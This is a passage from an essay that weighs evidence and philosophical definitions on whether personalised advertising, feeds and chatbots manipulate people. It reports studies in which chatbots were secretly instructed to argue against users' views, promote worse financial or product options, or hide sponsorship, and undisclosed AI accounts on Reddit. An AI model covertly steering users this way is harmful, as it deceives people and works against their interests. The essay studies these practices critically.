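A vulnerability can make a person willing to pay more. One customer may offer $12 because they love the product, another because they have no car and can't reach a cheaper shop, and a third because the product's glossy presentation has misled them. In Susser and colleagues' terms, the customer without a car has a structural vulnerability if poverty is the cause. A pricing model that estimates only how much each customer will pay need not distinguish between these cases. It would raise the price for all three, and the customer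 who can't get to another shop would be the least able to refuse.

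## How much personalised influence changes what people do

The claim that personalised influence changes what people do needs its own evidence, because a platform can predict behaviour accurately without changing it. Some of the harshest critics of technology companies doubt that the companies change behaviour much.

### Is targeted advertising oversold?

In his 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*, Tim Hwang, a writer who once worked on AI policy at Google, compared online advertising to American mortgage lending before the 2008 crash. He argued that advertisers can't inspect what they buy and that much of it is worth little, because software fakes some of the clicks and people block or ignore many of the advertisements. Spending on online advertising has kept growing since then, which either is evidence against his argument or means that advertisers are overpaying by even more.

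Doctorow thinks that Zuboff and her allies believe the industry's sales pitch. On his blog, Pluralistic, he says platforms tell advertisers that their competitors ask people to buy a product, while the platforms order them to. He adds that the people who buy advertising have always been easier to fool than consumers. In a summary of his book published by Boing Boing (2020), he says he doesn't believe that the big firms built a "mind-control ray" to sell fidget spinners and that Cambridge Analytica then hijacked it.

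Most advertisers can't tell which of their advertisements are useless, so they keep paying for them. Lewis and Rao (2013) explain why in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. They analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms advertised to some people and, at random, not to others. A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person over two weeks. If the retailer kept half of each sale as profit, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. The average person spent $7 with the retailer in that time, but most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot, so individual spending had a standard deviation of $75, which makes a 35-cent rise hard to detect.

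An experiment has to pick out the 35 cents against that variation. With N people in each group, the expected result is:

Effect ÷ standard error = √(N / 2) × (0.35 / 75)

With a million people in each group, the campaign's effect would be 3.3 times its standard error, enough to show that the campaign did something. With 100,000 in each group, the ratio falls to 1.04, which means the effect is about the size of an ordinary chance difference. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on a campaign is more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser whose best estimate was a 25% profit might be unable to rule out a 25% loss or a 75% profit.

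Many advertisers compare people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't, instead of running an experiment. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra buyer, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the platform shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the comparison will include a false effect 600 times as large as the real one. Even if the targeted people had a 1.1% chance of buying and everyone else had a 1% chance, the false effect would be six times as large as the real one.

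eBay discovered how misleading such comparisons can be when it stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name. Almost all the visitors it might have lost came through the ordinary search results instead, as Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in 2015. The advertisements had been taking credit for people who were already on their way.

These findings weaken both the industry's sales pitch and any criticism that treats firms' spending on targeting as proof that it works. They don't show that advertising fails. The 35 cents in Lewis and Rao's example is a 5% rise in sales, which most retailers would welcome, but it would be nearly undetectable in an experiment with 200,000 people.

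### Matching advertisements to personality

The best-known evidence that psychological targeting works comes from Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who in 2017 reported on three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred people's personalities from the pages they had liked. For a beauty retailer, they made one advertisement for extraverts, showing a woman dancing in a crowd, and a quieter one for introverts. People were about 50% more likely to buy when the advertisement matched their inferred personality. In two campaigns for phone games, matching raised clicks and installations by roughly 20% to 40%.

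The retailer had only about 390 purchases from 3.1 million people, so the gain works out at roughly five extra buyers per 100,000 people, from about ten to about 15. That could be worthwhile for a shop, since a matched advertisement costs no more to show than a mismatched one, but it is far from controlling anyone. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* treats the study as an impressive sign of what such knowledge can do, but also stresses that Matz's team never claimed to be able to target every individual successfully.

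Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that even this gain might not be real. Matz's team chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected who within each audience saw which advertisement, based on who was likely to respond. If some of the supposed extraverts loved parties and others had merely liked a page about them, the software could have shown the dancing woman mostly to the party-lovers and the quieter advertisement to a different sort of person. The two groups would then have differed before seeing either advertisement, as in a comparison with no random assignment.

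Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's delivery software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because the software would have had to find better customers for the matching version of the advertisement in both kinds of audience and for several products. But such software is designed to find the people who suit an advertisement, so that doesn't seem far-fetched to me. The study is reasonable evidence that matching and delivery together raise sales, but weak evidence of how much the psychological matching contributes.

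*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised the firm's success at swaying voters through their particular psychological vulnerabilities. The British data protection regulator later examined the firm's records and found mostly standard methods, along with doubts among the firm's staff about their accuracy. Nobody ran a randomised trial of the campaigns, so their exact effect is unknown, and the evidence that it was large comes mainly from the firm's own advertising.

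In 2020, Hunt Allcott and a large team of academics tested the effects of political advertising by working with Meta to remove political advertisements from the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the American presidential election. More than 60,000 people took part. The team found no detectable effect on turnout, on how people felt about the candidates or on political knowledge. Part of the reason may be that campaigns had aimed most of their presidential advertisements at their own supporters, often to ask for money.

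### Two early experiments on Facebook

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook placed a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million people's feeds. It included a button marked "I Voted" and photographs of friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 other users saw the reminder without the photographs, and a similar number saw no reminder. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, checked public voting records for several million of these people. Those who saw the reminder with photographs were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than those who saw no reminder. The reminder without photographs made no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, including those of friends it influenced indirectly.

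Facebook chose the faces using data about each user's friendships, so this was personalisation, and the personalised part seems to have caused the effect. It didn't depend on knowing anyone's weaknesses, because most people care what their friends do.

The second experiment, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014, concerned emotion. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from the feeds of one group of users and some negative posts from the feeds of another. The study covered 689,003 people. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points.

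The public reacted angrily, partly because Facebook hadn't told the people involved. But the result is weak evidence of power over people's moods. It shows that a feed can alter what people write, but they may have been matching the tone of the conversation without feeling any different.

### What happens when the feed changes

Switching off personalised ranking is a more direct way to find out what it does. In another of the 2020 election experiments, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, knowledge and reported political behaviour didn't detectably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources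 by about a third and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

The fall in time spent is a large behavioural effect, and it is the one the company has most reason to care about, because the more screens people view, the more advertising space it can sell. The effect premise is much better supported for how long people scroll than for what they believe.

The null results on attitudes do not rule out an effect, for two reasons. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison differed somewhat from the usual one. Also, people who had used a ranked feed for years might keep the opinions it had given them after they stopped using it.

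An experiment on X supports the second of these points. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, publishing the results in 2026. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several current issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was removed. If that is typical, experiments that turn ranking off will miss much of its earlier effect.

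Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 election campaign, about 1,250 people saw either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Their feelings towards the other party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale, colder with more such posts and warmer with fewer. The researchers compared this to the ordinary change in American partisan feeling over about three years. Two points is small for one person, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and nobody yet knows whether the effect would build up or level off with longer exposure.

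### What a chatbot gains from knowing the user

Conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than feeds and advertisements do. The think tank AEI describes a study of the 2024 presidential election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the two previous elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people.

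To measure how much a chatbot gains from knowing whom it is talking to, researchers have to compare a persuasive chatbot that has personal information with an equally persuasive one that doesn't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison so far in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation typically moved people's views by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt raised it by as much as 27%. Personalising the arguments added less than one point.

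Smaller studies disagree about the size of the gain. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters their opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that its opponent would end up agreeing more were 81% higher than with a human debater, which would take a 30% chance to about 44%. Without the details, its lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance. These results suggest a large benefit from personal data but don't establish one, because a clear lead in one group and an unclear lead in another don't show that the two groups differ. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also found that messages ChatGPT had matched to a psychological profile were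 more influential than unmatched ones, across seven small studies with 1,788 people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no sign that customised messages did much better than a single generic one.

The results of a covert experiment on Reddit are consistent with those of the largest study. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a forum where people post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), about 18% of comments tailored to the poster's inferred characteristics earned an award, against 17% of generic ones. The team abandoned publication after the forum's moderators objected. People on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so the rates would be lower elsewhere, but the one-point gap suggests that tailoring added little.

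One reason for the small gap may be that any conversation is already tailored. A chatbot with no profile still answers the objection the person has just typed. Another may be that much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from the number of claims it makes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, its advantage over the debaters disappeared, even after the debaters had received coaching. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly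 predicted how far people moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

The researchers don't know why more claims persuade more. They suggest that a long list may be more likely to include an argument that a given person is receptive to. A persuader who can make 37 claims has less need to know in advance which one will work, so making many claims may be an easy substitute for the psychological insight that critics worry about.

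These experiments tested fairly crude personalisation. Most gave the model a few demographic details or a personality score. None let a system learn over months which approach worked on which person, as the training process in Williams and colleagues' simulations did with invented users. The evidence counts against the idea that a short profile gives an AI special power over someone, but we can infer much less from it about a system that has recorded a person's reactions for years.

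### From the laboratory to the phone

Effects also shrink once people leave the experiment. Hackenburg's team contacted its participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate test, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

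Outside a paid study, people also have to agree to talk to a chatbot. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom one campaign contacted before the 2026 midterm elections replied to its chatbot. If each of those who replied had moved by ten points, the average shift among everyone contacted would have been 0.17 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements in those elections and did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weaker evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking to a chatbot.

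The cost of reaching people also limits how much a campaign can save by using AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75 when that cost is included, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but not revolutionary.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot or feed doesn't have this problem. Its users come back every day, tell it about their lives and ask for its opinion, so hidden steering should work on them if it works at all.

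### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

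| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation's effect was about ten times as large as the hidden effect on the finer measure of attitudes, and about 20 times as large on the yes-or-no question. The hidden effect is so small that its exact size is uncertain. With roughly 1,050 people in each group, chance alone would typically move a simple comparison of two groups by about 0.04 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier views makes the estimate more precise.

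Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. Most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, so someone who used it for recipes and emails for eight weeks may have seen very few of its arguments, while everyone in the third group had a whole conversation about the policy. The experiment therefore gives a realistic estimate of what a company could achieve by hiding arguments in ordinary use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding them.

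The open conversation's 21-point effect would probably fade too. At the rate Hackenburg's team observed, about three points would remain after several months. The gap between hidden and open persuasion would then be much narrower, although the effect of hidden persuasion might also fade.

The result is a problem for Zuboff, who holds that firms can steer people remotely and below their awareness. In this experiment, an AI system had eight weeks, a willing audience and knowledge of each person's starting opinion, yet it had little effect on them. The result is less of a problem for Susser, whose definition of manipulation doesn't require the influence to succeed. But he does worry that people can't resist what they don't notice, which would lead us to expect hidden influence to be unusually strong, and here it was weak.

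However, the researchers did not look for anyone's weak points, and they chose a subject on which people already had an opinion. Both limits matter because hidden influence appears far stronger when people ask for advice on a decision they haven't yet made.

### Does hiding the influence make it stronger?

Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads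 by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which always paid more. A chatbot instructed to promote the worse fund cut the share who chose correctly from 64% to 34%.

These effects are very large by the standards of advertising, and they required no personal profile. But the choices were hypothetical or had small stakes, and people had no strong view beforehand. An adviser has a lot of influence over people who don't know the answer and have no other source of information.

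In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect of secrecy on shoppers choosing an e-book, holding other conditions constant. When a chatbot was told to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, against 22.4% with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, the figure fell to 40.7%. Secrecy therefore removed about half the chatbot's effect, presumably because the most persuasive things a seller can say also sound like selling. The secretive chatbot still increased the share choosing sponsored books by 18 percentage points over the search page, and few people noticed its influence.

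Warning people about attempts to influence them has mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that disclosed its intent to persuade was less persuasive on all 60 political issues, by at least two points on each. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which used AI to argue people out of conspiracy theories, a similar warning made no detectable difference. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest didn't help them choose the better fund either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that warnings didn't eliminate the advantage of matching political messages to people's personalities.

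Disclosing an influence does not reliably remove most of its strength, so secrecy is not the main source of that strength. People can know that a message is meant to persuade them and still find it persuasive, sometimes because it contains good arguments. Critics who object mainly to the effects of personalisation should therefore also worry about open persuasion and about who controls the adviser that people consult.

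### Small effects on large numbers of people

Defenders of the effect premise often reply that a tiny average effect matters when a platform has a billion users. If a change to the feed makes each user 0.1 percentage points more likely to do something, a million more people will do it. Kramer's team similarly argued that even a very slight effect on the words people used on Facebook would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

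Close elections are the strongest argument for this reply. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes out of roughly 14 million. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so about 39,000 switches in the right places would have reversed the result. That is fewer than 0.3% of the voters, a change too small for an experiment with a few thousand people to detect.

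An experiment that can't rule out a small effect may not be able to confirm one either. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. Among a billion people, that is a million extra actions, give or take two million. Multiplying by a large number makes the result sound more important, but it doesn't make the effect any more certain.

The reply also fails when influences cancel out. If two rival campaigns each win over 0.1% of an electorate of 100 million from the other, 200,000 people change their votes but the totals stay the same. A platform owner who quietly favours one side in the ranking is more worrying in this respect than advertisers who bid against each other, because the other side can't buy the same influence.

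Whether small changes in the behaviour of a million people add up to something serious depends on what changes. If a platform persuades a million people to buy a different brand of toothpaste, the brand's owner will care very much, but the buyers may have lost nothing. It would be more serious if the platform caused a million people to miss a vote.

A second defence is that an average can hide a badly affected minority. All three of these cases would produce the same result in an experiment:

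| Share of users who are susceptible | Increase in each one's chance of acting | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 10% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 2% | 50 points | 1 point |

In the last case, most people are right to say the system has no effect on them, but it has an overwhelming effect on one person in 50, which would be 20 million people among a billion users. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot behaved similarly, treating 98% of its users well.

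A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, but the average limits how many there can be, as long as the influence pushes nobody the other way. An average effect of one point is compatible with 2% of people moving by 50 points, but not with 10%. There must also be some evidence that such a minority exists. Hackenburg's team compared 49 groups, defined by demographics, politics and psychology, and found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged only from 3.3 to 9.0 points. That suggests that openness to argument is fairly evenly spread. We can infer little from it about gambling or compulsive spending, where losses often fall heavily on a few people. If those people were 2% of users, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20, so researchers would have to recruit them deliberately.

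## When personalised influence counts as manipulation

Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works, not on how large its effect is. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, one open conversation moved people much further than the hidden arguments did, but most people would call only the hidden arguments manipulative. The classification premise therefore needs a definition of manipulation, and Susser and colleagues give an especially influential one in *Online Manipulation*.

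### Persuasion, coercion and hidden influence

They distinguish two ways of influencing a decision: changing a person's options, or changing how the person understands them. Their example is the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would earn the team more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both approaches leave the team free to refuse, and both count as persuasion, which they define narrowly as appealing openly to someone's ability to weigh reasons and incentives.

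An employer who threatens to fire anyone who goes home may be coercing her staff. Coercion leaves people with only one acceptable option, but it doesn't impair their ability to choose. They have to understand the threat to give in to it, and afterwards they can explain exactly why they stayed.

Manipulation interferes with that ability. Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They say a manipulated person "feels played", rather than used as a coerced person does, because they find out only later, if at all, what influenced their decision.

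Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. If the manager has no authority to fire anyone, her threat is also a deception, because her team stays late believing something false. Nearly all deception is manipulation on this account, but a manipulator can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

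Nudges are harder to classify. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of a choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, which rules out nutrition labels. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they say that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly meets both conditions, although the benefit may justify it. They are less sure about a Minnesota campaign that told residents that 90% of them already paid their taxes. The figure was true, but the state may have hidden its aim of getting the other 10% to copy the majority.

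### Open temptation and hidden help

Two examples about martinis show why Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as central to manipulation. In both, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, your friends want company, so they parade the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because you could see what your friends were doing and try to resist, so the decision was yours, even if it was a bad one.

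In the second, other friends know that you worry about gaining weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles, suspect nothing and stay sober. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated you, although you made the better decision by your own standards.

The second verdict is open to doubt. Susser and colleagues argue that you would feel manipulated if you learned the truth, because someone else's reasons had motivated you. But the worry about your weight was your own, and they don't suggest that the articles were false. Your friends hid only their part in bringing the facts to your attention. If that is enough to make their influence manipulation, much tactful help is manipulation too. Susser and colleagues can accept this, because they think a greater benefit sometimes justifies manipulation. But then calling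 something manipulation doesn't show that anyone did wrong on balance.

### Why they judge practices

Manipulation, like deception, has to affect its target. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it deceives no one. Similarly, an influence that never affects the target's decision-making is only attempted manipulation. Proving that a firm had manipulated a particular user would therefore take evidence of both the firm's intentions and the user's thoughts, and outsiders can rarely get evidence of the user's thoughts.

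Susser and colleagues think hidden interference with how someone decides is manipulation even if the person would have made the same choice anyway. They disagree with the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued that manipulation causes people to act against their presumed will. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better. On their view, an A/B test can't rule out manipulation, because it only measures changes in what people do.

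Susser and colleagues concentrate on manipulative practices, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices are hidden, exploit vulnerabilities and target particular people, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary. Hidden influence works by exploiting a vulnerability, and targeting is an added worry because it should make the practice more effective.

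This lets critics classify a practice without first proving the effect premise, but they still need some evidence about effects. If repeated experiments found that a hidden tactic had no influence on anyone's decisions, a reasonable person would stop expecting it to result in manipulation. The claim that targeting makes influence more effective is also an empirical prediction, and the largest comparison of tailored and untailored arguments gives it little support.

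### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, the company could monitor posts, pictures and other activity to detect when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could use its platform to reach teenagers as young as 14 at such moments. Facebook replied that the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues note that Facebook did not deny being able to use the information that way. They are unsure whether it did so, but they consider the practice manipulative "beyond any doubt", since few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment.

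Susser and colleagues reach the same verdict on Cambridge Analytica, which claimed to have personality profiles of about 220 million American voters. Christopher Wylie, a whistleblower who had worked there, said the firm used people's profiles to target their "inner demons". Voters were unlikely to know that anyone had tailored an advertisement to them, or how. Susser and colleagues add that, unlike in the Facebook case, we know the firm engaged in the practice. That is too confident, because the evidence comes largely from the firm itself and Wylie. If Cambridge Analytica mainly used standard methods, as the British regulator's findings suggest, it overstated how much it used this manipulative practice.

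Uber gives them a more mixed set of cases. Its maps combined current and predicted demand, so a driver who headed for a busy-looking area might find no customers there. Its app lined up the next passenger before the current trip ended, which made it slightly harder to stop working than to carry on. Drivers could switch this off, but it came back on after breaks. Drivers who tried to log off might also get messages saying they were close to an earnings target.

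| Practice | Hidden? | Exploits a vulnerability? | Targeted at individuals? | Verdict of Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements timed to teenagers' insecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulative, if Facebook did it |
| Cambridge Analytica's tailored messages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulative |
| Uber's maps of demand | Yes | Yes, drivers' lack of information | No | Manipulative |
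| Uber's automatic queueing | No | Yes, drivers' need for time to decide | No | Not obviously manipulative |
| Uber's messages to stay online | No | Yes, people's preoccupation with goals | Not significantly | Not manipulative |

The maps count as manipulative even without personalisation, which shows how much hiddenness matters. Whether the messages are manipulative depends on how much a driver must know for the influence not to be hidden. Drivers can see the message and guess that Uber wants them to keep driving, but they may not know that the company was drawing on research into how people respond to goals. Susser and colleagues evidently think the rough guess is enough.

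By that standard, another of Uber's practices looks worse than the messages, although Susser and colleagues describe it without judging it. Some employees used female personas when they wrote to drivers, most of whom were men, because experiments suggested that men would respond more. A driver who thinks a woman at Uber is writing to him is mistaken about both who is writing and why.

### Can manipulation be open?

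Many philosophers think that people can manipulate each other openly. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that the colleague will lose a promotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging and peer pressure are also usually obvious to their targets.

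Susser and colleagues answer that if Janice can't resist the guilt, her father has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons, as she did in the first martini case. Neither description fits well. A guilty conscience doesn't remove a person's acceptable options as a threat of dismissal can. And if her father has persuaded her instead, he has used what Susser and colleagues call the paradigm of respectful influence.

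In their companion article, Susser and colleagues instead suspect that open guilt-trippers are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. That may be true of some, but a teenager who nags for a new phone isn't trying to hide anything.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, adds two cases from the internet. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products and knows exactly why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir people up, and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still becomes more resentful of the left. Klenk thinks that both women are manipulated, although the influence is not hidden from either of them.

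Klenk also has an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on customers' pride manipulates the inattentive ones but not the alert ones, even though he does the same thing to both. Klenk worries that this view would shift blame to victims who could have been more alert, and would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining firms.

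Susser and colleagues can answer most of this by focusing on manipulative practices, which depend on whether the influencer tried to conceal the influence. A salesman's attempt still counts even if the customer notices it. They also draw the opposite political conclusion from the one Klenk fears, arguing that because people can't defend themselves against what they can't see, we should begin by holding the few powerful companies that control the tools to account. It is harder for them to answer the objection that some manipulation is open, which has led other philosophers to define manipulation without requiring it to be hidden.

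### One app under four definitions

An invented case makes the differences between these definitions easier to see. Anna and Ben use the same video app, which shows each person the clips it predicts they will watch for longest. Anna worries about her health. Late at night, alarming but accurate clips about rare diseases keep her watching for an hour after she meant to sleep, so the app shows her more of them. Ben gets recipes, which he cooks and enjoys. Every clip is labelled "Recommended for you". Nobody at the company knows about either pattern.

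In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Anna's fear is out of proportion to her risk, so her feed leads her away from an ideal, while Ben's feed does not. But Noggle judged an influence by the manipulator's own ideals, and software has none. Barnhill's version avoids this difficulty because it depends on whether the influence typically works against the target's own interests.

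Noggle's definition reverses both martini verdicts. The friends with the drinks manipulate you, because they are trying to make you want something they know you have reason to avoid. The friends with the articles don't, because they are directing your attention to something relevant.

Noggle's early definition did not easily cover pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging need not have a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In his 2025 book *Manipulation* he offers a broader account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against one's own better judgement. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle says it remains to be seen whether the claim that pressure works this way will convince others. If it does, Anna's feed counts as manipulation even if she understands exactly how it works, because she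 keeps watching when she thinks she should be asleep.

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. A stream of clips chosen by predicting what will hold Anna's attention at midnight does little to engage that capacity. But Ben probably doesn't reflect much before watching a recipe either. Whether he is being manipulated depends on how much reflection is sufficient, which Susser and colleagues point out is a question about values. They also find a tension in Sunstein's view. He allows that hidden manipulation of a kidnapper might be justified. But if it is, the manipulator seems to have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as the situation required, so by Sunstein's definition it wouldn't be manipulation.

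In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein begins a list of test cases with an app that learns which videos users will click on and builds each of them a feed to maximise engagement. Some teenagers seem to become addicted to it. He now doubts that any single definition of manipulation will cover all the cases, and offers two accounts of his own. He also proposes a legal right against manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition would be enough for that purpose.

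For Klenk, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. So if the makers of a meditation app send reminders because reminders increase use of the app, and would have sent them even if they revealed no reason to meditate, the reminders are manipulative. Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes would also count as manipulation.

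Anna's and Ben's feeds both fail Klenk's test. A recipe clip may give Ben an excellent reason to watch, but the app would have shown him anything else that held his attention as long. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, makes much the same point about YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. He now calls this lack of concern "indifference" rather than "carelessness", because "carelessness" suggested laziness to people and many manipulators plan carefully.

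| Definition | Anna's feed | Ben's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: intentionally hidden influence | Hidden, but nobody intended it | No, he can guess why he sees recipes |
| Noggle, 2025: influence that works by inducing a mistake | Yes | No |
| Sunstein, 2015: too little engagement of reflection | Probably | Unclear |
| Klenk: indifference to whether the influence reveals reasons | Yes | Yes |

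Klenk accepts that his definition counts a great many ordinary sales as manipulation. He doesn't regard this as a flaw, because he thinks manipulation is often harmless, as when parents steer small children. For critics of personalisation, a broad definition makes the classification premise easy to establish, since nearly every feed that maximises engagement will qualify. But it makes the wrongness premise much harder to establish, because critics have to explain what is wrong with showing Ben his recipes. Noggle's definition covers fewer cases, but critics have a better prospect of showing that each one is objectionable.

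Shlomo Cohen, in another book from 2025, denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as whether it exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency or has effects the person doesn't want. This fits the app example, because Anna's feed has all three features and Ben's has at most one. It also means there may be no exact point at which recommending becomes manipulating, so lawmakers who need one would have to choose it for practical reasons.

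### When nobody chose the tactic

Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional because they think accidental influences don't undermine people's sense that their decisions are their own. We all know that the weather or a chance remark can affect us without our noticing, but we don't expect anyone to be secretly meddling with our decisions, and we ought to be able to assume that nobody is.

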